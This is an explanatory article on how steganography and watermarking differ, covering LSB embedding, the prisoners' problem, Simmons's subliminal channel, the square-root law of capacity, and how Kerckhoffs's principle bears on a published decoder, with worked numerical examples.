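# Steganography versus Watermarking: Different Goals, and What Publishing the Decoder Does to a Hidden Payload

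## What are hidden messages, watermarks, decoders and keys?

Steganography is hiding a message so that an observer does not notice it exists. Watermarking is embedding a signal in an object to show where the object came from, who owns it or who received it. A spy who writes in milk between the inked lines of a letter home is using steganography, because the milk dries invisible and reappears when heated. A mint that works a portrait into the paper of a banknote is watermarking. In the textbook *Digital Watermarking and Steganography*, Cox and colleagues (2008) distinguish the two by what the message is about. A watermark is a message about the object that carries it, whereas the spy's secret is unrelated to the family news in the letter.

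Digital steganography and digital watermarking use the same few parts. If outsiders learn how to read the hidden data, whether either scheme still works depends on which of those parts they have.

### The parts of a scheme

*A Review of Data Hiding in Digital Images* (Lin and Delp, 2001) gives a short example of a message hidden in ordinary text: "I'm feeling really stuffy. Emily's medicine wasn't strong enough without another febrifuge." The second letters of the words spell "meet me at nine".

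The *cover* is the innocent-looking object that carries the hidden data, here a grumble about a cold. The *payload* is the hidden data, here the appointment. *Embedding* is putting the payload in, and the result is the *marked object*, which much of the literature calls a "stego-object". No unmarked version of this note ever existed, because the writer chose each word for its second letter while writing. With a photograph, the sender usually alters a finished picture. Both count as embedding. In *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods* (Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues, 2025), the sender may either create or modify the object.

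A *decoder* is the procedure that reads the payload out of a marked object. For the note, it is a single instruction to take the second letter of every word. A *detector* returns only whether a mark is present, or how likely that is. Writers often use "detector" for both, which can hide the difference. Cox and colleagues describe an image scheme whose decoder always returns a 345-bit message. Given an unmarked picture, it returns 345 random bits with no sign that they are meaningless, so it can't be used to tell whether a picture is marked. Other schemes only detect. They output what Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, call a confidence measure, a number for how likely it is that a given mark is in the object.

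The last part is the *key*, a secret value that the embedding and decoding procedures take as input. Lin and Delp write embedding as a function, Z = f(X, M, K), where X is the cover, M the payload, K the key and Z the marked object. To recover M, the recipient needs Z and the matching key, and in most applications should not need the original X. The note about the cold uses a *keyless scheme*. It has no K, so anyone who knows the second-letter rule can read it. In a *keyed scheme*, reading the payload requires both the method and the key.

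### Three bits in one pixel

The most common digital method hides data in the last binary digit of the numbers that make up a picture. A computer stores each pixel of a typical colour image as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and each number has eight binary digits. Changing the first digit moves the number by 128, which is easy to see, but changing the last one, called the least significant bit or LSB, moves it by only 1, which is too small to see.

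*Steganography and Watermarking*, a university lecture by Barradas (2025), gives the example of hiding the letter A. The letter's standard computer code is 01000001, so the first three payload bits are 0, 1 and 0, which fit in one pixel.

| | Before | In binary | Payload bit | After, in binary | After | Decoder reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 39 | 00100111 | 0 | 00100110 | 38 | 0 |
| Green | 233 | 11101001 | 1 | 11101001 | 233 | 1 |
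| Blue | 200 | 11001000 | 0 | 11001000 | 200 | 0 |

The embedder overwrites the last binary digit of each color value with a payload bit. The red value, 39, ends in 1 but needs to end in 0, so it becomes 38. Green already ends in the 1 it needs and blue in the 0, so neither changes. The decoder reads the last digits, getting 0 from an even number and 1 from an odd one. Five more bits, in the next two pixels, complete the letter.

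The decoder will produce bits from any picture, because every number is either even or odd, so a string of last digits is no evidence that somebody hid something. A person who suspects a message has to check whether the digits make sense. The payload is also very easy to damage. Lin and Delp used a program called Steganos to hide one line of text in a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels, and the program read the line back without trouble. After they added faint random noise, typically a single brightness step per pixel, Steganos could not recover the text. It wrongly classified the picture as containing encrypted data and prompted for a decryption key. A mark's ability to survive this sort of treatment is its *robustness*, and plain LSB embedding has almost none.

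It has no secrecy either, once the method is out, because the last digits sit in a fixed order for anyone to collect. The usual repair is to let a key decide where the payload goes. Barradas shows a very simple version in which the key sets the starting point: divide the key by 27, and the remainder is the position of the first pixel to use. That leaves only 27 possible starting points, and an outsider who knows the method can try them all in no time. A better version appears in Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*. Sender and recipient share a secret key and expand it into a long stream of random-looking numbers, and those numbers pick out the pixels that carry the payload. The recipient, with the same key, generates the same numbers and visits the same pixels in the same order. An outsider who knows every detail of the procedure except the key does not know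 which pixels to read. (The outsider may still manage to show that *something* is in the picture, since LSB embedding tends to leave statistical traces.)

### The prisoners and the warden

Most writing on steganography takes its account of the outsider and his aims from the "prisoners' problem", which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated cells may write to each other, but only through messengers who work for the warden. The warden lets a letter pass only if he can read all of it and it looks harmless. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they have to exchange the plan in letters that the warden reads.

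In Anderson and Petitcolas's retelling, the prisoners are named Alice and Bob, and the warden, Willie, throws them into solitary confinement if he detects any encrypted message. *Warden* has since become the general name for an observer who inspects the traffic between two parties for hidden messages. Retellings tend to leave out part of Simmons's original story. His warden carries the letters because he hopes to trick one prisoner into believing a forged or altered letter. The prisoners know this, and will write only if they can check that a letter really comes from the other.

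A warden who only reads the traffic is *passive*, and one who alters it is *active*. Postal censors have been both. During the First World War, a censor suspicious of a cable that read "Father is dead" changed "dead" to "deceased" and sent it on. The recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased, which revealed the code. Hiding a payload well is not enough against an active warden, because he can ruin a payload that he never finds.

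The warden wins as soon as he has good grounds for suspicion, even if he has not read the plan. Anderson and Petitcolas therefore offer a working definition of a secure scheme as one in which the warden, without the key, cannot tell ordinary covers from marked objects. This property, called *undetectability*, is much stronger than a picture looking normal to the eye.

It also separates steganography from encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The warden cannot read an encrypted letter, but he can see that it is secret, and that is enough to make him suspicious. The same problem arises outside prison. Petitcolas and colleagues give the example of an encrypted email between a known drug dealer and somebody the police do not yet suspect, where the email's existence gives the second person away. Anderson and Petitcolas report that a British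 police force found encrypting its radio was not enough, because criminals noticed encrypted traffic nearby and reacted to it.

A sender can both encrypt a message and hide it. Lin and Delp describe encrypting the message first and then embedding the result as the payload, so a warden who finds the payload still has to break the encryption to read it. This does little for Alice and Bob, who will already be in solitary because the warden found the payload. It matters far more to a sender who can accept the message being found as long as nobody else can read it.

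### From wire in the mould to patterns in the pixels

The first known watermarks are in Italian paper from the late thirteenth century, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *The Imagery of Early Watermarks*. The paper-maker bent fine wire into a design and fixed it to the mould that lifted the wet pulp out of the vat. The dried sheet kept the design, which is visible when the paper is held to the light. Guild rules of the time required craftsmen to put their own identifying symbol on their products, and the early watermarks look much like those symbols. Thousands of designs survive on record, and Vanderbilt University's *Watermarks* notes that they often identify the maker, place and time. These details are information about the sheet's *provenance*, which means where it came from and what has happened to it since.

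The portrait watermark in the modern $20 bill, Cox and colleagues' opening example, is out of sight in normal use and carries information about the bill, namely that it is genuine. It also helps expose counterfeits made by washing the ink off a $20 bill and printing $100 on the blank paper, because the watermark stays in the paper and still shows the $20 portrait.

A simple kind of digital watermark adds a faint fixed pattern to a picture, and the detector measures how strongly a picture correlates with that pattern. Suppose the pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, apparently at random and in equal numbers. The embedder adds 2 to the brightness of each +1 pixel and subtracts 2 from each −1 pixel. The detector multiplies the brightness of every pixel by its +1 or −1 and averages the results. For an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses roughly cancel, so the average is near 0. For a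 marked picture, the average is near 2, because the embedder and detector use the same sign for each pixel and so every pixel contributes an extra 2. The detector could report a mark for any average above 1.

The payload here is the smallest possible, just "this is marked", and it is spread over the whole picture, so random noise like the noise that wiped out the Steganos message would hardly change the average. The detector needs the pattern, but outsiders must not have it, because anyone who knows it can subtract it from a marked picture or add it to a picture of their own. Subtracting it is *removal*, which means changing a marked object so that its detector no longer detects the mark. Adding it is *forgery*, which means putting someone else's mark on an object that they did not produce.

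### Shared secrets and split secrets

A *pseudorandom function* takes a short key and any input, such as the number of a pixel, and returns an output that is always the same for that key and input. Without the key, no practical test can distinguish the outputs from coin flips, even given a great many of them. The owner of a picture can therefore keep one short key and recompute the +1 or −1 for any pixel when needed, instead of storing and guarding a separate secret number for each of several million pixels. The same function can choose which pixels carry the bits of a hidden message. Using a pseudorandom function lets a designer publish the whole method and keep only the key secret, a practice known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

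With a pseudorandom function, everyone who can check a mark holds the same secret as the person who made it. A *key pair* instead consists of a *private key*, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching *public key*, which the owner publishes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, but not to produce one. Anyone can also use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read.

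Anderson and Petitcolas explain that Simmons made up his story about prisoners to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report information such as the number of missiles, but not their locations. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how such a sensor could be used to cheat. The sensor's owner encrypts each report with the private key of a key pair, and the host country decrypts it with the public key. The host can therefore read every report before passing it on, but cannot fake one. To prove its origin, each report ends in an agreed string, such as 16 zeros after 48 bits of content, so a forger who submits a random 64-bit block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing an acceptable report.

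Now suppose that the owner has secretly built the system with two private keys, and that the one public key decrypts blocks encrypted with either. The owner uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the report, finds the agreed message and lets it through. At home, the owner reads the hidden bit by encrypting the same message under each private key and seeing which result matches the block that arrived. This slightly weakens the protection against forgery, because twice as many blocks now count as genuine and the forger's chance doubles to one in 32,768. Simmons argued that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the extra channel can be as hard for the host as breaking the cipher itself, even though the host has the public key and reads every report in full.

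## How do the goals of steganography and watermarking differ?

The hidden bit in the silo sensor's report had nothing to do with the report, and the sensor's owner could just as well have used any other block of numbers that the host country agreed to pass on. A museum that watermarks a photograph of one of its paintings, by contrast, cares about that particular photograph and uses the payload only to record who owns the photograph.

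Cox and colleagues explain the difference with a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. Histiaeus tattooed a message on a slave's scalp, waited for the hair to grow back and sent him to the city of Miletus, where the regent, Aristagoras, read a call to revolt against the Persian king. This was steganography, because Histiaeus valued the message and the man was only its carrier. If the tattoo had instead read "This slave belongs to Histiaeus", the same method of hiding would have been watermarking. Histiaeus would have valued the slave, and he could have uncovered the tattoo to prove ownership if anybody disputed his claim.

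The formal definitions in the same book follow this split. Watermarking is "imperceptibly altering" an object to embed a message about that object, and steganography is "undetectably altering" one to embed a secret message. Undetectability is the higher standard, since the change must get past the warden's statistical tests as well as his eyes. Petitcolas and colleagues distinguish the two by what an attacker must achieve. An attacker defeats steganography by discovering that the communication exists, but discovering a copyright mark is not enough to defeat it. Some copyright marks, such as a company logo laid over a picture, are not hidden at all.

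The cover is disposable in steganography. Kalker (2007), in *Digital Watermarking*, notes that a steganographer can pick any cover and may even distort it heavily. Pak (2018), in *Introduction to watermarking and steganography*, explains that the observer normally has no access to the original, so he cannot compare the two versions. A photographer watermarking a picture for sale doesn't have this freedom, because the customer is paying for the picture and wants it unspoiled.

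Kalker also describes a scheme that leaves the photograph unaltered. Sender and recipient agree on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of random-looking bits. The sender takes photographs until the hash of one matches the message, then sends that one. The scheme is secure but useless for long messages, since an eight-bit message takes around 256 photographs and a 20-bit message around a million. It would not help the photographer, who has to mark a picture she already has.

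### Noticed, read, removed, forged

An outsider can do four things to a payload, and each does different damage depending on what the payload is for.

| The outsider... | Steganography | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| notices the payload | The scheme has failed, even if nobody can read the message | Usually harmless, and sometimes the purpose |
| reads it | The secret is out, unless the sender encrypted it first | Usually harmless, and often intended |
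| removes it | The message is lost, but the sender can try another cover | The scheme has failed for that copy |
| forges one | The recipient may act on a false message | A fake passes as genuine, or the wrong person gets the credit or blame |

Steganography must hide the fact that a message exists, because Alice and Bob go to solitary confinement if the warden notices one. A watermark's existence can be public. The Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg invisibly marked the pictures on its website and announced this in a notice at the bottom of each page. Cox and colleagues explain that knowing about the mark helps deter copying. A banknote's watermark is likewise useful only if shoppers know about it.

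Cox and colleagues rank unauthorized reading by how much an outsider can learn. In the mildest case, the outsider can tell only that a payload is there. In the next, they can also tell different payloads apart, and in the worst, they can decipher them. Even the mildest case defeats Alice's purpose. Even the worst does no harm to an ordinary copyright notice, because the owner wants people to know whose picture it is. But reading can harm other uses of watermarking. Suppose a company marks television advertisements for free and earns its money by selling reports of when they were broadcast. A rival that can read the marks can sell the same reports without paying for any of the marking.

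Removal reverses the positions. When a hidden message gets lost, Alice hears nothing back and writes another letter. When a watermark gets lost, the pirate has what he wanted, a good copy with no sign of its owner. He may not even have to change the picture. Petitcolas and colleagues cut a marked picture into small tiles and placed them side by side on a web page. The browser displayed the picture exactly as before, pixel for pixel, but a program that downloads image files and checks them for marks would find only tiles, each too small to hold a usable mark. (One family of watermarks turns this row of the table upside down. A *fragile* watermark breaks when somebody edits the object, so its absence is evidence of tampering, which could be useful for photographs presented in court.)

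Forgery hurts both steganography and watermarking. If a steganographic scheme has no key, Bob can't know whether the hidden "tonight at nine" came from Alice or from the warden. A forged watermark can make a detector accept an altered document as authentic. A pirate can also use one to dispute ownership without removing the owner's mark, as Craver and colleagues pointed out in work that Petitcolas and colleagues describe. For example, a pixel might have brightness 100 in the owner's original and 102 in the published picture, because the owner's mark adds 2. The pirate invents a mark that subtracts 2 and claims to recover an original with brightness 104. Both parties then have an original and a mark that together give 102, and in many schemes nothing in the picture shows whose came first. Petitcolas and colleagues conclude that marks need outside support, such as a dated record held by a notary.

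### Which warden each one faces

The differences in the four rows explain why the two fields focus on different opponents. Steganographers often assume a passive warden. Pak even lists robustness among the properties that do not matter for steganography, arguing that noise is not a big issue in modern digital communication. That is true when a file arrives unchanged, but not when a photograph goes through a service that compresses every upload, since the compression unintentionally alters the file as an active warden would.

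According to Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, one of the most important questions about any hidden channel is whether the censor can add noise or can only allow or block whole messages. If he can add noise, the sender has to put the payload somewhere the censor cannot disturb without damaging the message. Petitcolas and colleagues describe a prisoner who writes a short story and encodes the message in the order of the towns where the action takes place. If the plot depends heavily enough on the towns, the warden cannot change one without wrecking the story, so he can only pass or block the whole story. The payload is tiny, however. With eight towns to choose from at each step, a step carries three bits, so the letter A from the pixel example would take three changes of scene.

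Petitcolas and colleagues call copyright marking simpler than hiding in one respect, since everyone may know that a video carries a mark. It is harder in another, because the marker faces an active opponent, the pirate, who will certainly try to erase the mark. The pirate has to limit the damage, since a ruined film is not worth stealing. This protects the mark less than it might seem to, because pirates often accept lower quality than the owner would, so they can alter the picture more to remove the mark than the owner could to embed it.

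### What a bigger payload costs

A scheme's *capacity* is the amount of payload it can carry. Capacity, undetectability and robustness trade off against each other because an embedder can make only limited changes to a cover without spoiling it.

Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, illustrates the conflict between capacity and undetectability with two absurd extremes. A payload of zero bits is perfectly undetectable, while a payload as large as the whole file probably ruins the picture, which any warden would notice. Between these extremes, the traces build up gradually as the payload grows. Overwriting the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness can change a 50 only to 51, and a 51 only to 50. If a picture has 1,200 pixels of brightness 50 and 800 of brightness 51, overwriting every last digit with random-looking bits leaves about 1,000 of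 each. The same levelling happens to 52 and 53, to 54 and 55, and so on, and Cox and colleagues note that this pattern practically never occurs in real pictures. Using only one pixel in a hundred hardly levels the pairs.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states the *square-root law*: the amount of information a sender can hide securely grows only with the square root of the space available for hiding it. A fixed rate, such as one pixel in a hundred, therefore does not stay safe as that space grows.

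Ker's simplest proof uses a picture made of independent black and white pixels. Suppose an ordinary pixel is white half the time, but a pixel carrying payload is white 60% of the time because the sender's method is slightly imperfect. The warden just counts white pixels. An ordinary picture of a million pixels has about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A payload spread over 10,000 pixels adds about 1,000 white ones, or two standard deviations.

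| Pixels in the cover | Pixels carrying payload | Extra white pixels | Typical chance variation | Extra ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 4 million | 40,000 (1%) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 4 million | 20,000 (0.5%) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 100 million | 100,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

At a fixed rate of 1%, the payload gets easier to detect as the cover grows, and in the largest picture any warden would notice it. To keep the risk constant, a sender with a hundred times the space can hide only ten times as much. If the payload grows faster than the square root of the cover, the warden can make his detector as accurate as he likes for large enough covers, and if it grows more slowly, every possible detector ends up close to guessing. The cover can also be a whole album, so Alice can't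 avoid this limit by spreading the payload over many photographs.

Pixels in real pictures are not independent of one another, and much of the later work tests whether this affects the square root law. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved a version of the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues, 2008) tested three real hiding methods and found that the detectors of the time performed as the law predicts. By 2019, embedding programs could choose the changes that are hardest to detect, and detectors examined far more features of a picture. Vlasov repeated the experiments with these newer tools on two large sets of images and found that the law still held, though a slightly more generous formula, the square root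 of N times the logarithm of N for a picture of N pixels, seemed to fit better. Measuring capacity in bits per pixel is therefore misleading, and both Ker and Vlasov question the practice.

The square-root law applies to imperfect schemes, which leave some statistical difference between marked objects and ordinary ones. If a scheme leaves none, capacity grows in proportion to the size of the cover. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists four methods that achieve this relative to the text that a given language model would produce. Ker also shows that the sender keeps the square-root allowance only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload. A short key allows only a limited number of ways to scatter the payload over the pixels, which a detector can eventually exploit.

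A watermarker working under the same square root law often needs to embed only a few bits. Cox and colleagues estimate that a mark telling a recorder whether it may copy a piece of music needs only four to eight bits every ten seconds. Identifying a television advertisement takes at least 24 bits, enough to number more than 16 million advertisements. Many schemes convey only that the mark is present.

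Such small payloads leave room for repetition. Suppose the owner adds the ±2 brightness pattern from the previous section to a picture of a million pixels, where brightness typically varies by 50 from pixel to pixel. When the detector averages all million products, the picture's own variation shrinks to 0.05, and the mark's contribution of 2 is 40 times that. Kalker gives the general rule that this margin equals the strength of the mark divided by the variation of the picture, multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels used. To carry 24 bits, the owner can give each bit its own 41,667 pixels, which leaves a margin of about 8 per bit. For 1,000 bits the margin is about 1.3, and the detector gets roughly one bit in ten wrong even before any attack. If a pirate's processing halves the strength of the mark, the 24-bit identifier still has a margin of 4 per bit and almost always comes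 through intact, but about a quarter of the bits in the 1,000-bit payload are wrong.

In this example the owner has altered every pixel in the picture, a fixed rate of 100%, and under the square-root law any fixed rate eventually exposes the sender. That is acceptable here because the mark's existence doesn't have to be secret. Petitcolas and colleagues suspected that the trade-off between robustness and data rate is too sharp for any single scheme to meet every need. They did not consider this a disaster, since most applications need only some of the properties.

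### Marks kept secret from the people who carry them

Cox and colleagues treat two properties of a payload as independent: whether it is about the cover, and whether its existence is secret. The silo sensor's hidden bit is unrelated to its cover and secret, while the Hermitage's mark is related and public. In the late 1940s, radio stations commonly put an inaudible time code into their broadcasts. The code was unrelated to the programme and public, since a time signal is useful only to people who know about it, so it was neither steganography nor watermarking. The remaining combination, a secret payload about the object that carries it, mixes the two goals.

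In 1981 British newspapers were printing confidential cabinet documents. Rumour has it that Margaret Thatcher gave each minister a copy whose word spacing encoded the minister's name, so that a leaked photograph of the page would identify the leaker. Five bits are enough to distinguish 32 recipients. Petitcolas and colleagues call such a payload a *fingerprint*, a hidden serial number that shows which customer or recipient passed a copy on. They describe a trial in electronic publishing that moved lines of text up or down by a three-hundredth of an inch, each shift encoding a zero or a one. Most people could not notice the shifts, which survived several generations of photocopying. The tracking dots that many colour printers add to a page are also marks of this sort.

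A fingerprint is a watermark in the sense that its message is about the copy that carries it. But a minister who knows about the spacing can retype the page, so detection does real harm, as it does in steganography. Removal also defeats the mark, and forgery is worse than usual because it can frame an innocent colleague. Even without forgery, Cox and colleagues warn, a chance match can lead to a false accusation of theft. A fingerprint can be both hidden and robust because its payload is only five bits, which leaves plenty of room to repeat it and keep it inconspicuous.

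The person carrying the mark is also the warden, and he may work with other recipients. Two ministers who compare their copies will see that the spacing differs, and so learn that there is a mark and where it is. More generally, in a *collusion attack*, several holders combine their differently marked copies into one that identifies nobody. Cox and colleagues report a general belief that a fairly small number of copies is enough. They consider the risk serious where an attacker can buy a dozen players that each mark films differently, and slight in a film studio, where one employee is unlikely to obtain many versions of the same clip.

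The mark's existence does not always have to be secret, though. Kalker presents fingerprinting as an alternative to software that blocks copying, because it lets the owner trace unauthorised copies afterwards. The owner can announce that every copy carries its buyer's identity, which may itself deter unauthorised copying. In that case the owner has to conceal only where the mark is and how to alter it.

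### The same pixels for either purpose

These distinctions don't depend on how the payload gets into the cover. The previous section used overwriting last binary digits as the standard example of hiding a message, and Kalker uses the same method to make a watermark. The owner and checker share a secret random-looking array of zeros and ones, one for each pixel. To embed a 0, the owner overwrites all the last digits with the array, and to embed a 1, with the array's zeros and ones swapped. The checker compares the picture's last digits with the array.

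Suppose the picture has 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 in all, and an attacker flips a quarter of the last digits. If the payload was 0, about 196,600 digits still match the array. In an unmarked picture about 131,000 would match, give or take 256, so the checker is very unlikely to be mistaken. Plain last-digit embedding of a message has almost no robustness, but this scheme is extremely robust by this measure because it uses all 262,144 digits to carry a single bit.

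Kalker points out that the rule limiting the attacker to changing a quarter of the digits has nothing to do with what people can see, and that it allows him less distortion than the owner caused. A real pirate would replace all the last digits with random ones, and no viewer would notice. The scheme's purpose makes it a watermark, but it works poorly as one.

Experts can classify the same hidden message as either steganography or watermarking. The first letters of the chapters in *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book published anonymously in 1499, spell out a Latin sentence usually translated as "Father Francesco Columna loves Polia". Cox and colleagues describe this as an early relative of the watermark, while Petitcolas and colleagues include it among methods of hiding messages. If Columna was signing his work, he presumably hoped that someone would eventually notice the letters, but if he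 was hiding a love affair, his scheme failed when readers noticed them.

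## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say about a hidden payload?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a design rule that a scheme should need no secret except its key. The sentence hidden in *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili* is weakly protected by this standard, because its only protection was that readers had not yet thought of stringing together the first letters of the chapters. Anyone who hears of the trick can now copy out the sentence in a few minutes. A hidden payload can stay safe after its decoding method is published if the scheme relies only on a secret key.

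### A cipher the enemy may capture

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), in which Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use for years. One is that the system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

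Kerckhoffs explained that he objected to secrecy in the material part of a system, such as tables, codebooks and machines, and not to secrecy of the key. He worried about how many people would have to hold this material. A few commanders-in-chief might manage to guard a codebook, but if every officer in charge of a column carried one, the army could lose it in any engagement. For this reason alone he condemned the codebook that the French army was using. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's improved grille, a metal plate with holes that show where to write each letter. He thought it might be unbreakable, but it was useless to an army because it depended on secrecy.

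Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could describe to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He expected some readers to object that a cipher everyone knows can't be completely unbreakable. He conceded that it could not be mathematically unbreakable, but insisted that it could be in practice.

Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, and he treated steganography as older and separate. He described it as the art of writing without arousing suspicion of a secret, practised when an obviously secret letter was as dangerous as a plain confession. Even in the seventeenth century, when the Earl of Somerset was tried for poisoning, Francis Bacon held it against him that he wrote to his friends in cipher. The abbot Trithemius devised one of the older methods, which replaced each letter of a message with a word so that the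 result read like a letter or a prayer. Kerckhoffs saw no reason to call him the father of modern cryptography. Later writers applied Kerckhoffs's requirement to hidden payloads.

### Why a secret method is worth so little

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned Kerckhoffs's requirement into a starting assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". In his model, the enemy knows every operation the sender might perform on a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender picked.

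Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered first that a secret method can count as part of the key. If the warden knows that Alice uses one of a thousand hiding rules, her choice of rule is a key of about ten bits, and a computer can quickly try them all. The key is also hard to change, because Alice must invent a new rule and get it to Bob. Shannon's second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, since somebody will find the system out.

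Shannon also wrote that a system with only one key "has no secrecy", because the codebreaker can undo the one possible operation as easily as the recipient can. He left hidden messages out of his theory, calling concealment "primarily a psychological problem". His point about a single key still applies to them, because it depends only on the recipient and the outsider having the same information.

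### What a published decoder gives away

A keyless scheme has one fixed decoder, which gives everyone the same payload from a given object. Suppose Alice and Bob read their messages by taking the second letter of each word, and a newspaper prints this rule.

1. The warden can read old payloads. If he kept copies of earlier letters, he now has every appointment they contain, and Alice can't take any of them back.
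2. He can spot new ones. He applies the rule to each letter that passes and looks for sense. The rule produces a string from any letter, but second letters seldom spell a sentence by accident.
3. He can filter them out, by holding back the letters that carry a payload or changing a few words in them.
4. He can forge them, since composing a note to fit the rule is no harder for him than for Alice. If a decoder gives no hint of how to embed, he can try one cover after another until one decodes to what he wants, like the sender in Kalker's example who kept taking photographs.

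Alice has to replace the scheme because she can't repair it, and everyone who used it has to learn the new one. The same happened with some printers' tracking dots, except that those printers were already in people's offices.

### Method, key and detector access

"The decoder is out" can mean three different things. An outsider may have learned the *method*, for instance from a paper or source code. They may have obtained the *key*. Or they may have *detector access*, meaning they can submit objects and see the results while somebody else holds the key.

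The only secret in a keyless scheme is its method. Leaking the key of a keyed scheme does as much damage as publishing a keyless decoder, but only to objects marked under that key, and the owner can use a new key from then on. An outsider who can only run the detector learns neither the method nor the key, but can, for instance, keep altering a marked picture until the detector no longer finds a mark. If a company distributes a checking program that contains a shared secret key, anyone who takes the program apart gets both the method and the key.

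Unlike a cipher, steganography must keep the unmodified cover secret as well as the key. Provos and Honeyman (2003), in *Hide and Seek*, compare its reliance on a key to Kerckhoffs's principle but add that anyone who can compare the cover with the marked object sees the changes at once. The comparison also reveals part of the payload. Provos (2001), in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis*, estimates that it exposes about half the embedded bits, since roughly the other half already matched the cover and needed no change. He considers the problem easy to avoid by taking a new photograph and discarding the original.

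### Forty synonyms

Alice has a text with 40 places where either of two synonyms fits, such as "big" and "large" or "begin" and "start". She and Bob share a list that labels one word in each pair as first and the other as second. She wants to send the word NORTH, which takes 40 bits in the standard computer code, eight for each letter.

Without a key, the first word of a pair means 0 and the second means 1. Once someone publishes the list of pairs and this rule, anyone can read the payload, NORTH.

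With a key, Alice puts the key and the number of each place into a pseudorandom function, which returns 0 or 1. Wherever it returns 1, she swaps the meanings, so that the first word stands for 1 and the second for 0. The letter N comes out like this:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function's output, Alice's key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
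| Word Alice writes | second | first | first | second | second | second | first | first |
| Bob reads, same key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function's output, a wrong key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warden reads, wrong key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the warden's eight bits are wrong, about what he would get by guessing. He can have the list, the rule and the source code of the pseudorandom function and still see only noise. (Alice should add something that changes from text to text, such as the date, to the function's input. Otherwise the swaps in her second letter are the same as in her first, and by comparing the two letters the warden can tell where the payloads agree.)

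The key does not protect the payload from damage. The warden knows the list, so he can flip a coin for each of the 40 places in every letter he carries and write in whichever word comes up. The letters still make sense, but Bob cannot recover the payload.

The key does not fully prevent forgery either. If the warden sets the synonyms at random, Bob will almost certainly read gibberish and know that something is wrong. But suppose the warden has guessed from other evidence that the payload is NORTH. The codes for NORTH and SOUTH differ in only seven of the 40 bits, four in the first letter and three in the third. Even without the key, the warden can make Bob read SOUTH by switching the synonyms at those seven places. To prevent this, Alice has to use some of her places for a keyed checksum, a few extra bits that only a holder of the key can compute.

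The scheme also fails at the main goal of steganography, which is to hide that a message exists. Suppose writers normally choose the first word 80% of the time. An ordinary text then has about 32 first words in its 40 places, with a standard deviation of 2.5. After the random swaps, Alice's payload bits behave like fair coin flips, so her text has about 20. That is 4.7 standard deviations below the ordinary average, and only about one ordinary text in 46,000 would have 20 or fewer.

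If the warden counts first words and flags every text with 26 or fewer, he catches about 98% of Alice's letters and wrongly flags about 2% of everyone else's. Changing the key doesn't help Alice, since any good key produces the same even split. The key protects what the message says, but to hide that there is a message, Alice must make her word choices follow the same 80–20 pattern as everyone else's.

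### Encrypting the payload first

Encryption does not solve this problem. If Alice encrypts NORTH with a good cipher and embeds the result without any swaps, the encrypted bits are again about half zeros and half ones, so she again writes about 20 first words. She might have done slightly better without encryption, because the plain code for NORTH contains 23 zeros, which gives the keyless version 23 first words, 3.6 standard deviations below normal.

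Provos describes the same effect in pictures, where an encrypted payload weakens any bias towards 0 or 1 in the bits it replaces. In the earlier example, random-looking bits similarly evened out the numbers of pixels with brightness 50 and 51.

Encryption does make a published decoder less useful to a warden. If he runs it on every letter, he can no longer look for words that make sense and has to rely on counts like the one above. If writers chose evenly between the two synonyms, he could not use this count to tell an encrypted payload from ordinary writing.

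### Searching for the key

When the method is published, a keyed scheme also can't protect the message if its key is easy to guess. Suppose Alice's key is one of the million most common passwords. The warden decodes her text with each of them. A wrong password gives 40 random bits, which have about a one in 110 million chance of spelling a five-letter English word, if there are around 10,000 such words. Across a million wrong passwords, he expects about 0.01 false words, so if NORTH turns up, he can be fairly sure he has found the message.

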